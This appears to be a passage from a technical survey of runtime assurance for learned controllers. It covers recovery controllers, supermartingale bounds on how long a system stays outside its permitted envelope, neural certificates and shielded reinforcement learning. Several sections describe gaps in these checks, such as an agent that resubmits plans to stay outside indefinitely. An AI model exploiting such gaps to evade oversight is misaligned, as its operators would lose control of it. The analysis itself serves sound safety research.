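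The software then computes a recoverable region, which contains no failure state and which the system never leaves under the recovery controller. It computes the states reachable from an initial set until every new set lies within those already computed, at which point the guarantee holds for unlimited time. The process may never reach that point, because the computed sets are somewhat larger than the true ones and the errors add up. An earlier conference paper by the same group, *Provable Correct and Adaptive Simplex Architecture for Bounded-Liveness Properties*, reports that their reachability tool, HyPro, could verify such deadlines only after they had added several optimisations.

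During operation, the switching logic predicts one control cycle ahead. If every state that could follow the agent's proposed action lies in the recoverable region, it allows the action. Otherwise, the software tries to prove that the recovery controller can also recover from the new states. If it succeeds, it adds them to the region and lets the agent continue. If it fails, it can search for a patch, a short sequence of actions that leads back into the region. The recovery controller takes over only if that search also fails.

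One of the two systems Maderbacher and colleagues tested is a pair of connected water tanks. Neither tank may fill above 0.8 m, and if the level in the right tank falls below 0.12 m, it must reach 0.3 m within 30 time units. They paired the recovery controller with an agent that never let any water in. The switching logic kept the agent in control for as long as possible, so the recovery controller took over at the last moment when it could still meet the deadline. If an agent makes no effort to return, a limit enforced this way is likely to become the usual length of an excursion.

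The second system is a simulated racing car on simplified versions of the Spielberg and Silverstone circuits. The car must never leave the track. It may enter the kerbs, which take up the outer tenth of the road on each side, but has to leave them within 2 time units. The recovery controller steers to the centre line and stops, which is easy to verify but useless for racing. An overly small recoverable region therefore makes the car slow down where it was safe.

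To save time, the software enlarges each new state into a box and tries to prove the whole box safe, so that one proof also covers nearby states. The table shows the results over 15,000 control cycles, or seven and a half laps, when the car started without any verified region.

| Enlargement | Interventions by the recovery controller | Extensions of the region |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 123 | 2,945 |
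| 0.5 | 142 | 1,329 |
| 0.75 | 189 | 1,133 |
| 1.0 | 268 | 803 |

The software made fewer than a third as many extensions with the largest boxes as with the smallest, but the recovery controller intervened more than twice as often. Larger boxes more often include a state from which the proof fails, and the software then rejects the whole box.

Computing an initial region for the track took about 20 minutes on a desktop computer. Each proof during the race took less than a second, and a check without a proof took about 10 milliseconds. If a second is too long to wait, Maderbacher and colleagues suggest running the proofs in the background while the recovery controller drives. Searching for patches was much slower, taking 4 hours for ten simulated laps at Spielberg and 18 hours for ten at Silverstone, so they recommend doing this search in a simulator before deployment. In all these proofs,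 the car is a single point that changes speed instantly and has 36 possible headings.

In their conference paper, Maderbacher and colleagues say they are, to their knowledge, the first to construct Simplex architectures for bounded-liveness requirements. Abate, Feron and Coogan (2019), in *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications*, had already enforced a related class of requirements, including periodic return to a region, but they took the backup controller and its assured region as given.

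Their design lets the agent leave the assured region if it can show a way back. At each step the agent submits a plan of limited length, and the software checks that the plan returns the system to the region despite any disturbance within the limits. The software then carries out the first action and stores the rest. If the agent's next plan fails the check, the software follows the stored one. In a demonstration, a person drove a one-tenth-scale car that had to pass a marker at more than 2 m per second. The driver accelerated past the point where the car could still stop in time, then gave commands that might have made it too slow. The software took over with the stored plan, and the car passed the marker fast enough.

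With this design, the system can always get back within a fixed number of steps, but it may never do so. Instead of following the plan it submitted, the agent can submit a new one at every step, each with a valid way back, and remain outside indefinitely unless the requirement itself includes a deadline. The clock in the architecture of Maderbacher and colleagues prevents this because it keeps running regardless of what the agent proposes.

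### Limiting the number of excursions

None of these bounds limits how often the drone leaves its corridor. A recovery may lower V from 10 to 1, but the delivery software can then steer the drone out again and raise V back to 10.

The simplest solution is never to hand control back to the agent. In the basic design of Abate and colleagues, the backup controller keeps control permanently after the agent's first failed plan. They note that the software could reactivate the agent instead, but warn that the agent may propose unsafe actions again. Heydari Shahna and colleagues offer a way to hand control back repeatedly while still limiting how often the recovery controller has to take over.

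The paper considers a robot driving to a fixed goal under a policy trained by reinforcement learning. A function V measures how much of the task remains and is zero only at the goal. A supervisor checks V after each action. If V has fallen by a required amount, the policy keeps control. If not, a recovery controller takes over, but the action has already happened and may have increased V. The paper calls this increase a debt, and its theorem requires an upper bound q on it.

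The recovery controller records the value of V when it takes over. It returns control to the policy only when V is at least r below that value, the robot is in a state from which the policy has been verified, and a minimum time has passed. The proof relies on r > q, which ensures that each recovery lowers V by more than the policy's last action can have raised it.

Let B₁, B₂ and so on be the values of V at the start of successive recoveries. A recovery that gives control back ends with V at Bⱼ − r or lower. The policy's accepted actions only reduce V further, and the action that triggers the next recovery adds at most q. Therefore

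Bⱼ₊₁ ≤ Bⱼ − (r − q).

This applies the ranking argument to whole cycles of recovery and normal operation instead of single steps. Suppose V is 12 when the first recovery begins, each recovery lowers V by 3, and a rejected action raises it by at most 1. V then falls by at least 2 per cycle, so at most six cycles can complete. If a recovery lowered V by only 1, V could return to 12 every time and the switching might never end.

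Heydari Shahna and colleagues also show that each period under either controller is finite, so the robot reaches the goal after a finite number of steps. The theorem requires exact state measurements, valid bounds on all disturbances, and certificates for both controllers that refer to the same model. The paper gives a procedure for constructing these certificates but does not guarantee that it will find any.

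The robot was simulated 20 times with the repayment rule and 20 times without it, using the same starting points and disturbances. It reached the goal in all 20 runs with the rule and in 18 without it. In the other two, the supervisor stopped the robot because its rules allowed no further action, which is not the same as a collision. A difference of two runs could easily be due to chance, and the paper presents the counts as descriptive only.

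The learned policy and the recovery controller each reached the goal in all 20 runs when used alone, so the failures occurred only when the supervisor switched between them. Without the rule, the robot returned to the learned policy 796 times, and in 742 of those cases the recovery controller had not made up enough lost progress. With the rule, it returned 320 times and had always made up enough, but this only confirms that the software applied the rule.

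They also ran 24 trials on a 6,000 kg robot on asphalt and soft ground, with the supervisor making a decision every 50 milliseconds. The recovery controller took control eight times, and each time it met the repayment condition and gave control back. Heydari Shahna and colleagues state that neither the simulations nor the trials verify the theorem's conditions for the systems they tested. For instance, the robot estimated its position from camera images, but the theorem assumes exact measurements.

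The theorem is about reaching a goal and does not limit time outside an operating envelope. A recovery begins when progress stalls, which can happen well inside the approved limits. An operator could adapt the theorem to a single delivery by letting V measure the remaining task and ensuring that every exit from the corridor triggers a recovery. In the example with V = 12, the theorem allows at most seven recoveries, including the last, which ends at the destination. If each recovery also brought the drone back into the corridor within 20 seconds, the drone would spend at most 140 seconds outside per delivery. The customer-service agent has no final goal because new messages keep arriving. For such an agent, the operator has to limit the number of excursions by other means, such as requiring a minimum time inside the envelope between excursions.

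## Expected and probable return times from supermartingales

Because of gusts, the delivery drone has no worst-case bound on its return time, but an endless run of outward gusts has probability zero. In *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates*, Neustroev, Giacobbe and Lukina (2025) consider guarantees that must cover such paths unreasonably conservative in many practical cases. If a ranking function falls on average rather than at every step, engineers can still bound the mean return time and the probability of a long return time.

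### Stopping times and supermartingales

A stopping time is a random time that an observer can recognise when it arrives, without knowing the future. The drone's return time T is a stopping time, since its present position shows whether it is back. The start of the last gust before the return is not one, because nobody can tell at that moment whether another gust will come before the drone returns.

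A conditional expectation is the average of a quantity over everything that could happen next, given everything that has happened so far. Suppose the drone is 9 m outside its corridor, and in one second it will be 8 m outside with probability 3/4 or 10 m outside with probability 1/4. The conditional expectation of its distance after that second is 8.5 m.

A supermartingale is a sequence of random values in which the conditional expectation of the next value is never higher than the current value. A gambler's money is an example if every bet is fair or unfavourable, even though the gambler can still win several bets in a row.

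A ranking supermartingale also has to fall by a fixed amount on average. Chakarov and Sankaranarayanan introduced the idea in 2013 to prove that programs with random choices terminate. Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues (2021), in *Stability Verification in Stochastic Control Systems via Neural Network Supermartingales*, applied it to control systems. They require a continuous function V that is never negative and a decrease margin ε > 0 such that, from every state x outside the target set,

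E[V(x⁺)] ≤ V(x) − ε

where x⁺ is the random next state under the controller. Here the target set is the operating envelope. The only difference from an ordinary ranking function is that the inequality applies to the average next value instead of every possible one.

We can therefore keep the function from still air, V = d + 1, with V = 0 more than a metre inside the edge. From any position outside, V changes by the same amount as d, so V falls by 0.5 per second on average.

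Finding V is sometimes routine. For programs with only linear arithmetic, *Algorithmic Analysis of Qualitative and Quantitative Termination Problems for Affine Probabilistic Programs* (Chatterjee, Fu and colleagues, 2015) gives an algorithm that finds a linear ranking supermartingale whenever one exists. The algorithm runs in polynomial time if every nonrandom choice is adversarial. For learned controllers, engineers can train a neural network to serve as V and then check it.

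### The expected return time

The mean return time satisfies

E[T] ≤ V(x)/ε.

To prove this, let Vᵢ be the value of V after i steps, and freeze it once the system is back in the envelope. Step i lowers the average of V by at least ε in those runs that are still outside, and leaves it unchanged in the others. Hence

E[Vᵢ₊₁] ≤ E[Vᵢ] − ε·P(T > i).

Adding up the first n steps gives

0 ≤ E[Vₙ] ≤ V(x) − ε·(P(T > 0) + P(T > 1) + … + P(T > n−1)).

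The sum in brackets is therefore at most V(x)/ε for every n. As n grows, the sum approaches E[T], because a return that takes k steps counts once in each of the first k terms. Since the sum stays finite, P(T > i) must shrink to zero, so the system returns with probability 1.

When the drone is 9 m out, V is 10 and the mean return time is at most 10/0.5 = 20 seconds. If the drone moves exactly 1 m each second, inwards with probability 3/4 and outwards with probability 1/4, the true mean is 18 seconds. The bound is 2 seconds higher because of the extra metre in V.

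An operator can recompute the bound during an excursion. If the drone is 4 m out after half a minute, V is 5 and the mean remaining time outside is at most 10 seconds. If it has drifted to 14 m, the bound is 30 seconds. The time already spent outside doesn't affect the bound, provided that the average decrease in V holds regardless of what happened before.

The disturbance can be partly adversarial. In an example from Chatterjee and colleagues, a counter moves up or down by 1 in each round. A helpful player picks the direction with probability 0.6 and a hostile player with probability 0.4. If the helpful player always picks "down" and the hostile player always picks "up", the counter falls by 0.2 per round on average. Similarly, if a drone's controller prevails in 60% of seconds and the wind has the worst possible effect in the rest, the mean return time is at most 10/0.2 = 50 seconds. The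 bound holds however the wind behaves, because the inequality holds for every possible wind in each second.

Computing the mean return time exactly is usually much harder than bounding it. Chatterjee and colleagues give a small program whose counter starts at 1 and goes up by 1 or down by 2 with equal probability until it falls below 1. Its mean running time is an irrational number, 2(5 + √5) steps.

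### The probability of a long return

*Concentration-Bound Analysis for Probabilistic Programs and Probabilistic Recurrence Relations* (2020) notes that a bound on the probability of a very long run describes running time in much more detail than a mean does. Lechner and colleagues derive two such bounds.

The first uses Markov's inequality. Returns that take at least t steps contribute at least t·P(T ≥ t) to the mean, and the mean is at most V(x)/ε. Therefore

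P(T ≥ t) ≤ V(x)/(εt).

For the drone, this bound is 20/t, with t in seconds. The probability that the return takes 50 seconds or more is at most 40%, and the bound falls to 1% only at 2,000 seconds, more than half an hour.

The second bound needs one more fact, that V never changes by more than c in a single step. With V short for its starting value V(x), it is

P(T ≥ t) ≤ A·exp(−tε²/(2(c+ε)²)), where A = exp(εV/(c+ε)²).

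The proof adds back what V should have lost. Let

Yᵢ = Vᵢ + ε·min(i, T).

While the system is outside, the first term falls by at least ε on average and the second rises by exactly ε. After the return, neither changes. Y is therefore a supermartingale, and it changes by at most c + ε per step. Azuma's inequality limits how far such a sequence can climb. For any λ > 0,

P(Yₜ − Y₀ ≥ λ) ≤ exp(−λ²/(2t(c+ε)²)).

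If the system is not back before step t, then Yₜ is at least εt, because V is never negative. Y has then climbed by at least εt − V. Setting λ = εt − V, which is positive once t exceeds V/ε, gives

P(T ≥ t) ≤ exp(−(εt − V)²/(2t(c+ε)²)).

Multiplying out the square and dropping the factor exp(−V²/(2t(c+ε)²)), which is never more than 1, gives the simpler formula.

For the drone, c is 1, so A is about 9.2 and the bound is 9.2·exp(−t/18). It falls to 1% at about 123 seconds, a sixteenth of the time Markov's bound takes. Before about 60 seconds, Markov's bound is lower. The exponential bound stays above 1 until 2V/ε, which is 40 seconds. At 50 seconds it is still 57%, while Markov's is 40%. Both bounds are valid, so the operator can always use the lower one.

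Lechner and colleagues define c as the greatest distance the state can move in one step, but their proof depends on the greatest change in V. The two are equal for the drone, but they would differ if an engineer chose V = 2(d + 1), which starts at 20 and falls by 1 per second on average. The drone still moves at most 1 m per second, so their definition gives c = 1, which would reduce the 1% time from 123 to 77 seconds although nothing about the drone had changed. The correct value is c = 2, because V can change by up to 2 per second, and this gives 123 seconds again. Chatterjee and colleagues avoid the problem by limiting the change in the ranking function.

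They also obtain tighter bounds from Hoeffding's inequality, which uses the width of the interval in which the changes lie. Y changes by between −0.5 and 1.5 each second, a width of 2, whereas Azuma's inequality allows for anything from −1.5 to 1.5. The table compares the results for a drone that starts 9 m out. The last row is exact and assumes the wind described earlier, which moves the drone 1 m inwards with probability 3/4 and 1 m outwards otherwise.

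| Method | Probability that the return takes 50 s or more | Time exceeded with at most 1% probability |
|---|---|---|
| Markov | At most 40% | 2,000 s |
| Azuma, simplified formula | At most 57% | 123 s |
| Azuma, before simplification | At most 37% | 120 s |
| Hoeffding | At most 11% | 71 s |
| Exact value for this wind | 0.3% | 43 s |

Even the best of these bounds is well above the exact value, because it has to hold for every wind with the same average and the same limit on each step. An operator who knows more about the wind can safely set a shorter time limit.

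The exponential bound is sensitive to the decrease margin ε. If the controller gained only 0.25 m per second, the bound on the mean would double to 40 seconds, but the 1% time would rise by a factor of about 2.5, from 123 to about 310 seconds. Slightly overestimating ε therefore causes a larger relative error in a claim about rare long returns than in one about the average.

When changes in V are unbounded, higher moments of T can help. *Guaranteed Bounds on Posterior Distributions of Discrete Probabilistic Programs with Loops* (2024) summarises work that bounds E[Tᵏ] and applies Markov's inequality to get P(T ≥ t) ≤ E[Tᵏ]/tᵏ. For the wind in the table, E[T²] is 378, so the second moment gives a 1% time of about 194 seconds. For large t, these bounds are weaker than exponential ones.

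### Where the premises can fail

The average decrease has to hold given everything that has happened so far, not just across many flights. Suppose that on half of all days the drone gains a steady 1 m per second, and on the other half the wind cancels its progress on average. The average gain over all flights would be 0.5 m per second, but ε would be zero on the windy days. The mean return time on those days could be infinite, which would make the overall mean infinite too.

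The decrease must also hold at every outside state the system can reach. The drone's controller might achieve its decrease of half a metre per second only within 20 m of the corridor, because the wind is stronger farther out. For such cases, *Stochastic Invariants for Probabilistic Termination* (2016) bounds the probability that the system ever reaches the states where the assumption fails. In one example, it uses Azuma's inequality to show that this probability is at most 5.06 in a million. In the wind from the table, a drone that starts 9 m out reaches 20 m before the corridor with probability (3⁹ − 1)/(3²⁰ − 1), or about 5.6 in a million. The operator can add this probability to the bound on the probability of a long return. The bound on the mean return time no longer holds, because a drone that gets beyond 20 m might never come back.

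#### Certain return with an infinite mean

The margin ε must be greater than zero. If d rises or falls by 1 m each second with equal probability, it follows a symmetric random walk. The walk is still a supermartingale outside the corridor, but ε = 0, so the bound V/ε is undefined.

The drone nevertheless returns with probability 1. If we stop the walk when it reaches either the corridor or some farther distance N, the average value of d at that moment equals its starting value, because d neither rises nor falls on average. The probability of reaching N first is therefore the starting value divided by N. From 9 m out, this is 9% for N = 100 and 0.9% for N = 1,000, and it shrinks to zero as N grows.

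The drone's mean return time, however, is infinite. To show this, let W = d(N − d), which is zero at the corridor and at N. One second later, W is either (d+1)(N−d−1) or (d−1)(N−d+1), and the average of the two is d(N − d) − 1. W therefore falls by exactly 1 per second on average, so the earlier proof holds with equality and the mean time to reach either end is exactly d(N − d). From 9 m out, this is 819 seconds for N = 100 and 8,919 seconds for N = 1,000. The drone cannot return before it has reached one of the two ends, so its mean return time is greater than d(N − d) for every N, and d(N − d) grows without limit as N increases.

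*New Approaches for Almost-Sure Termination of Probabilistic Programs* (2018) proves, under suitable conditions, that supermartingales with steps of bounded size but no fixed decrease still guarantee termination. The probability of running past time t then shrinks only in proportion to 1/√t, so an operator would have to wait four times as long to halve it. For example, about half of returns could take less than three minutes while 1% take more than about six days. If the step size is unbounded, the guaranteed rate is slower still, t^(−1/6).

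A proof of eventual return therefore does not by itself justify any limit on excursion length, and even the six-day figure depends on knowing exactly how this drone moves.

#### Rare but very long excursions

The mean return time can be small even if some excursions are extremely long. Suppose 999 returns in 1,000 take 10 seconds, and in the other one the recovery controller crashes and the drone hovers for 10,010 seconds (almost three hours) until a technician restarts it. The mean is 20 seconds, the same as the bound for the drone in wind.

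The expected remaining time is a valid ranking supermartingale for this system, with ε = 1. It starts at 20 and drops to 9 in the first second without a crash, but jumps to 10,009 after a crash. The largest change is therefore almost 10,000, and the exponential bound reaches 1% only after about 29 years. Markov's bound still reaches 1% at 2,000 seconds. Any claim that long returns are exponentially rare depends on c, so c has to account for equipment failures as well as wind.

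### The condition in continuous time

For a system that moves continuously under random disturbances, the average change in V per step is replaced by its average rate of change from a given state, which is computed by an operator called the generator. Neustroev and colleagues require this rate to be at most −ζ(t) outside the target, within the region their certificate covers, where ζ(t) is a positive function whose total over time grows without limit. Any positive constant qualifies. If ζ(t) is a constant ε, integrating instead of summing again bounds the mean return time by V/ε.

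If the drone has an average velocity μ and a noise strength σ, the generator of a function V(d) is

μV′ + ½σ²V″.

The second term does not appear in the deterministic condition. With μ = −0.5 and V = d, this term is zero and the rate is −0.5. From 9 m out, the mean return time is therefore at most 18 seconds, and V does not need the extra metre because the drone cannot jump over the edge. With V = d², the rate is −d + σ². In still air, this V falls everywhere outside the corridor, but with noise it rises on average wherever d is less than σ². A function that certifies return in a deterministic model may therefore fail to do so once the engineer adds noise.

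### When the system can leave again

Lechner and colleagues assume that the system cannot leave its target set after reaching it. The proofs above do not need this assumption because they freeze V at the first return. The bounds therefore hold for each excursion separately. The drone is at most 1 m out when it first appears outside, so V is at most 2. If the recovery controller takes over at once, the mean excursion lasts at most 4 seconds, and at most 1% of excursions last more than about 91 seconds.

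The total time outside is harder to bound. Ansaripour, Chatterjee and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Provably Stabilizing Neural Controllers for Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems*, note that an ordinary ranking supermartingale allows the system to leave and re-enter forever, since it restricts V only outside the target. They add conditions that are meant to rule this out. Let Δ be the greatest distance the system can move in one step and L the most that V can change per unit of distance. For some positive M, ε and δ,

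- V is never negative;
- V falls by at least ε on average from every state where V ≥ M, which includes some states inside the envelope;
- V is at least M + LΔ + δ everywhere outside the envelope.

The states where V ≤ M form a core inside the envelope. A single step out of the core can raise V to at most M + LΔ, so the system is still inside. To leave the envelope, V must then climb by a further δ although it is falling on average. A non-negative supermartingale that starts at v ever reaches a level λ with probability at most v/λ. The system therefore gets from there to the outside, without first going back to the core, with probability at most

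p = (M + LΔ)/(M + LΔ + δ).

Ansaripour and colleagues conclude that a system in the core leaves the envelope again with probability at most p, and does so N times with probability at most pᴺ. It would then eventually stay inside for good. From a starting state x, the expected total number of steps outside would be at most

V(x)/ε + (M + LΔ)(Γ + LΔ)/(δε),

where Γ is the highest value of V inside the envelope.

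This conclusion does not follow from the three conditions. The probability p covers one trip out of the core, and the conditions do not limit the number of trips because V may rise freely inside the core. A counterexample is a counter that goes up by 1 with probability 1/4 at each step and otherwise goes down by 1, or stays at 0 if it is already there. Let V be the counter's value, let the envelope contain 0, 1 and 2, and set M, L, Δ and δ to 1 and ε to 0.5. All three conditions hold, and the formula gives an upper bound of 12 on the average number of steps outside over an unlimited run from 0. But in the long run the counter spends 1/27 of its time at 3 or above, which is about 370 steps in every 10,000.

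The conclusion does hold if V also never rises on average inside the core. From the core, the system then leaves the envelope with probability at most M/(M + LΔ + δ), which is less than p, however many trips it makes. A drone in constantly changing wind is unlikely to meet this condition. If gusts always have at least some fixed chance of carrying it out of the envelope within the next few minutes, they will do so repeatedly, and its total time outside will grow without limit.

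An operator can still bound how fast it grows. Let b be the most that V can rise on average in one step from inside the envelope. Adding up the average changes over H steps, as in the first proof, gives

ε·(expected steps outside) ≤ V + b·(expected steps inside).

The expected number of steps outside is therefore at most (V + bH)/(ε + b), and the long-run share of time outside is at most b/(ε + b). If the delivery software raises V by at most 0.05 per second on average and the drone starts inside its corridor, the drone spends an average of at most 329 seconds of each hour outside, and at most about 9% of its time in the long run. If the operator knows the drone's maximum speed but nothing about the software, b is 1 and the bound on the long-run share rises to two-thirds. Software that always steers straight out of the corridor can keep the drone outside for two-thirds of the time, even though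 the mean excursion never exceeds 4 seconds.

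## Certificates for learned policies and what they assume about the dynamics

V = d + 1 works for the drone because the drone's recovery controller is simple enough to analyse by hand. If the controller is a neural network, an engineer usually can't guess a suitable V, and even a good guess is hard to check. Lechner and colleagues therefore train a second network to serve as V and use a program to prove that it meets the ranking condition. The mean return time is again at most V/ε, but this bound holds only for the system as the program models it.

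### Training a certificate and checking it

The method alternates between a learner, which trains a candidate V, and a verifier, which either proves that V is a ranking supermartingale or finds states where the proof fails.

1. The engineer lays a grid of points over the states outside the target set, so that every such state is less than a distance τ, called the mesh, from some grid point.
2. From each grid point, the learner simulates one step many times with random disturbances and stores the resulting states.
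3. The learner trains V until its average over the stored states is sufficiently far below its value at the grid point.
4. At each grid point, the verifier computes a guaranteed upper bound on the average next value of V. It checks that this bound is lower than the present value by more than an allowance τK.
5. If any grid point fails, the learner simulates more steps from the failing points and trains V again.

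The loop ends when a candidate passes or the allotted time runs out. If time runs out, the engineer knows no more about the controller than before.

The allowance τK extends the result to the states between grid points. A function's Lipschitz constant is the most its value can change per unit of change in its input. Let L_V, L_π and L_f be the constants of V, the policy and the dynamics, and let x be a state less than τ from the grid point x̃. The policy's actions at x and x̃ differ by at most L_πτ. Under the same disturbance, the next states therefore differ by at most L_f(1 + L_π)τ, and the values of V at those next states by at most L_V·L_f(1 + L_π)τ. The present values of V differ by at most L_Vτ. Together these differences come to τK, where

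K = L_V(L_f(L_π + 1) + 1).

If V falls by more than τK on average from x̃, it must also fall on average from x. The smallest amount by which the average fall exceeds τK at any grid point is a valid decrease margin ε for every state outside the envelope.

The size of the mesh affects the bound, even though it doesn't change how the drone flies. The drone's V has L_V = 1. Its controller always flies it inwards at the same speed, so L_π = 0, and its next position is its current position plus a movement, so L_f = 1. K is therefore 2. A 10 cm mesh reduces the margin from 0.5 to 0.3. When the drone starts 9 m out, this raises the bound on its mean return time from 20 seconds to 33. With a 1 cm mesh the bound is 21 seconds, and with a 25 cm mesh the check fails.

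Random samples are good enough for training V but not for a proof, because a sample average is only an estimate. The verifier divides the possible disturbances into cells, uses interval arithmetic to find a value that V cannot exceed in each cell, and combines these values into an upper bound on V's average. Each cell should be weighted by its probability. The formula in the paper weights cells by volume, which is correct only if the engineer has first transformed the disturbance into a uniform one. Lechner and colleagues compared their bounds with averages over 1,000 samples at 100 random states and found them tight even with a modest number of cells.

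A trained network can also output negative values, but a ranking supermartingale must be nonnegative. Lechner and colleagues add a constant to V after training, which leaves ε unchanged but raises V/ε and therefore the bound on the return time. Ansaripour and colleagues instead use a final network layer whose output is never negative.

### Systems with two state variables

Each of the three papers on neural supermartingales that this account draws on tests two systems, and every system has only two state variables.

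| Paper | System | Rounds of verification | Run time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lechner and colleagues | Linear system with limited control | 4 | 559 s in total |
| Lechner and colleagues | Inverted pendulum | 2 | 176 s in total |
| Ansaripour and colleagues | Linear system with limited control | 5 | 3,660 s in total |
| Ansaripour and colleagues | Inverted pendulum | 4 | 2,619 s in total |
| Neustroev and colleagues | Inverted pendulum | 3.2 on average | 14.9 s per round |
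| Neustroev and colleagues | Pair of randomly fluctuating quantities | 11.2 on average | 21.1 s per round |

The inverted pendulum is a rod that the controller has to balance upright despite random disturbances. Its state variables are its angle and angular velocity. The policies that Lechner and colleagues certified had two hidden layers of 128 units each, which is small by current standards but typical for control tasks.

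Ansaripour and colleagues train the policy and the certificate together, so the learner can also change the policy where the proof fails. They begin with a coarse set of training points and add every grid point at which the check fails. Their runs took much longer than those of Lechner and colleagues, probably because they used finer meshes and larger state spaces, and because V also has to fall on average in part of the target set. The target sets covered about 97% of the state space in the linear system and 98% in the pendulum, leaving out only two small rectangles at opposite edges. The experiments therefore don't show how the method would perform for an operator whose envelope is a narrow corridor.

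Neustroev and colleagues avoid the Lipschitz allowance for grid points by bounding V and its average rate of change over whole cells. If a cell fails, the verifier splits it in half along each dimension and checks the smaller cells, so it uses small cells only where larger ones fail. The averages in the table are over five runs with different random seeds, and the times exclude training. The certificates give the probability that the system reaches its target without entering an unsafe region, and the probability that it then stays there, but they don't bound how long it takes to reach the target.

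All three papers report success on both of their systems, but two small benchmarks per paper are too few to estimate how often the method would succeed elsewhere. The main obstacle is the number of state variables. With 1,000 grid points per variable, two variables require a million points. A drone's position and velocity in three dimensions take six variables, which require 10¹⁸ points. The size of the policy is less of a problem, since according to Ansaripour and colleagues the computation grows only linearly with it. It is unclear how to apply the method to the customer-service agent, because its state includes the text of a conversation, and changing one word can completely change what the agent does next.

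### Safe reinforcement learning and the return time

Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Safe reinforcement learning adds constraints during training, after it, or both. Most of these methods limit how often an agent breaks a rule or how likely it is to break one, and very few limit how long it takes to return to compliance.

The most common approach assigns a penalty to violations and limits the expected total penalty. If the penalty is 1 for every step outside the envelope, this limits the expected total time outside, provided that the method does not discount later penalties. One excursion of 100 steps counts the same as 100 excursions of one step.

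#### Thresholds on estimated risk

*Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna et al., 2020) splits the work between two learned policies. One pursues the task. The other takes over whenever a learned estimate of risk exceeds a threshold, and tries to lower that estimate. The estimate is first learned from recorded violations, so that the robot does not have to cause all of them itself, and it improves with experience. In six simulated tasks, the method's trade-off between successes and violations was 2 to 20 times as good as that of the next best method. On a physical robot that had to avoid obstacles, it was 3 times as good.

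This design does not limit the return time. The estimated risk is a sum of future violation probabilities, with the probability of a violation t steps ahead weighted by γᵗ, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.95, a violation certain to happen in 100 steps adds only 0.006 to the estimate. The recovery policy may also stay in control indefinitely if it cannot get the risk below the threshold. And since each training episode ends at the first violation, which is when an excursion begins, the method does not model what happens after the agent leaves its permitted states.

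#### Checking for a return within N steps

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) does include a deadline. Shielding means checking each action that an agent proposes and replacing it if it could lead to a violation. The method estimates the unknown dynamics from data using a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an uncertainty estimate with each prediction. The uncertainty is small near recorded data and larger elsewhere. The engineer supplies a linear recovery controller and an inner region that the system never leaves under that controller.

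Before each action, the software predicts what would happen if the agent took the action and the recovery controller then took over. For each of the next N steps, it computes an ellipsoid that should contain the state with a stated probability. It lets the agent act only if all the ellipsoids lie within the constraints and the last one lies in the inner region. Otherwise the recovery controller acts. The time needed for the check grows in proportion to N. A smaller N makes the check faster but stricter, because the recovery controller has fewer steps to reach the inner region.

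If an operator draws the envelope around the inner region, a successful check is a quantile claim about the return time: the system will be back within N steps with a stated probability if the recovery controller takes over after this action. This does not limit the length of the excursion, because the agent can pass a new check at every step and never come back, as in the design of Abate and colleagues. Even after a handover, the software gives control back to the agent as soon as a check succeeds, which may be before the system reaches the inner region. To get a deadline, the operator would have to keep the recovery controller in charge until the system returns, and start timing at the exit. If the operator instead draws the envelope around the outer constraints, the method gives no return time, because it treats leaving them as a failure.

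Goodall and Belardinelli take the size of each ellipsoid from the normal distribution of a single variable, which gives the stated probability for one linear limit but makes the ellipsoid too small for several at once. For a tolerance of 1 in 10,000 and 11 state variables, the ellipsoid contains only about 76% of a normal distribution. If the inner region has m flat sides, each side can add as much as the tolerance to the probability of missing the region, so the operator can correct for this by dividing the tolerance by m. The probability of staying within the constraints on the way back needs a further correction, because each ellipsoid covers only one of the N steps.

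The experiments cover ten simulated tasks, including balancing a pole on a cart, driving a car up a hill and steering around obstacles, with five runs of each. By the end of training, the shielded agent's measured safety probability was 1 on every task. Two earlier shielding methods did equally well, but they had exact models and faced no disturbances. Of the two methods that only limit expected cost, one earned more reward on an obstacle task (34.2, against 22.9 for the shielded agent) but had a measured safety probability of zero.

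Violations occurred early in training because the Gaussian process did not yet have enough data. This is consistent with the theorem, which assumes that the model's uncertainty estimates are accurate, but it means that the guarantee does not hold when an operator knows least about the system.

The largest task was Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot with 11 state variables that should hop forwards without falling. With N = 100, the shield overrode the agent at all 1,000 steps. The robot never fell, and it earned exactly the reward for staying upright. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute this to the simple recovery controller and the small inner region that it can keep invariant. I would therefore ask for the override rate alongside any claim of perfect safety, because a shield that never lets the agent act proves little about the agent. The theoretical guarantee was also much weaker than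 the measured result. A tolerance of 1 in 10,000 per step adds up to 10% over 1,000 steps, so the guaranteed probability of staying safe throughout is only 90%.

#### Deadlines as safety rules

*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) extends recovery-based shielding to regular safety properties. These are rules whose every violation can be recognised by a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states that reads events one at a time. Such a rule can depend on what happened earlier, for example "never issue a refund after cancelling the order". RECREG combines the state of the environment with the state of the automaton, so violating the rule means reaching a combined state marked "unsafe".

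RECREG trains a backup policy to minimise the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state. An action from the task policy is allowed only if this probability, with the backup policy in control afterwards, stays below the limit for that step. Unlike Recovery RL, RECREG does not discount later violations. A violation ten thousand steps away counts as much as one ten steps away, so the risk estimate contains no information about when a violation would occur.

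An operator can still write a deadline into the rule, much as Maderbacher and colleagues do with a clock. "No excursion lasts longer than 20 steps" is a regular safety property. Its automaton needs 22 states, 21 for counts of 0 to 20 consecutive steps outside and one for the violation, so the combined system has up to 22 times as many states as the original. RECREG would then limit the probability of an excursion longer than 20 steps. The same automaton construction works for a cap on total time outside if the count does not reset when the agent returns.

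The run needs a fixed end, though. A drone that flies forever in the random wind of the earlier examples will eventually meet enough consecutive gusts to miss any deadline, so the probability of ever missing it is 1 from every state and no action would pass. For a single delivery, the probability can be small. Goodall and Belardinelli suggest dividing the permitted risk equally among the steps of a finite run.

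The strength of the guarantee depends on what the operator knows. If the operator knows the transition probabilities, the guarantee applies from the beginning of training. If the software estimates these probabilities from data, the guarantee is statistical. If the software learns only the risk estimate, there is a proof that learning converges. In tests with finitely many states, the results agreed with the theory, while comparable methods could not reliably enforce the constraints. A version for larger environments uses a learned simulator. It reduced violations while still earning good rewards, but its guarantee requires the simulator to be well calibrated.

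### How model error lengthens the bound

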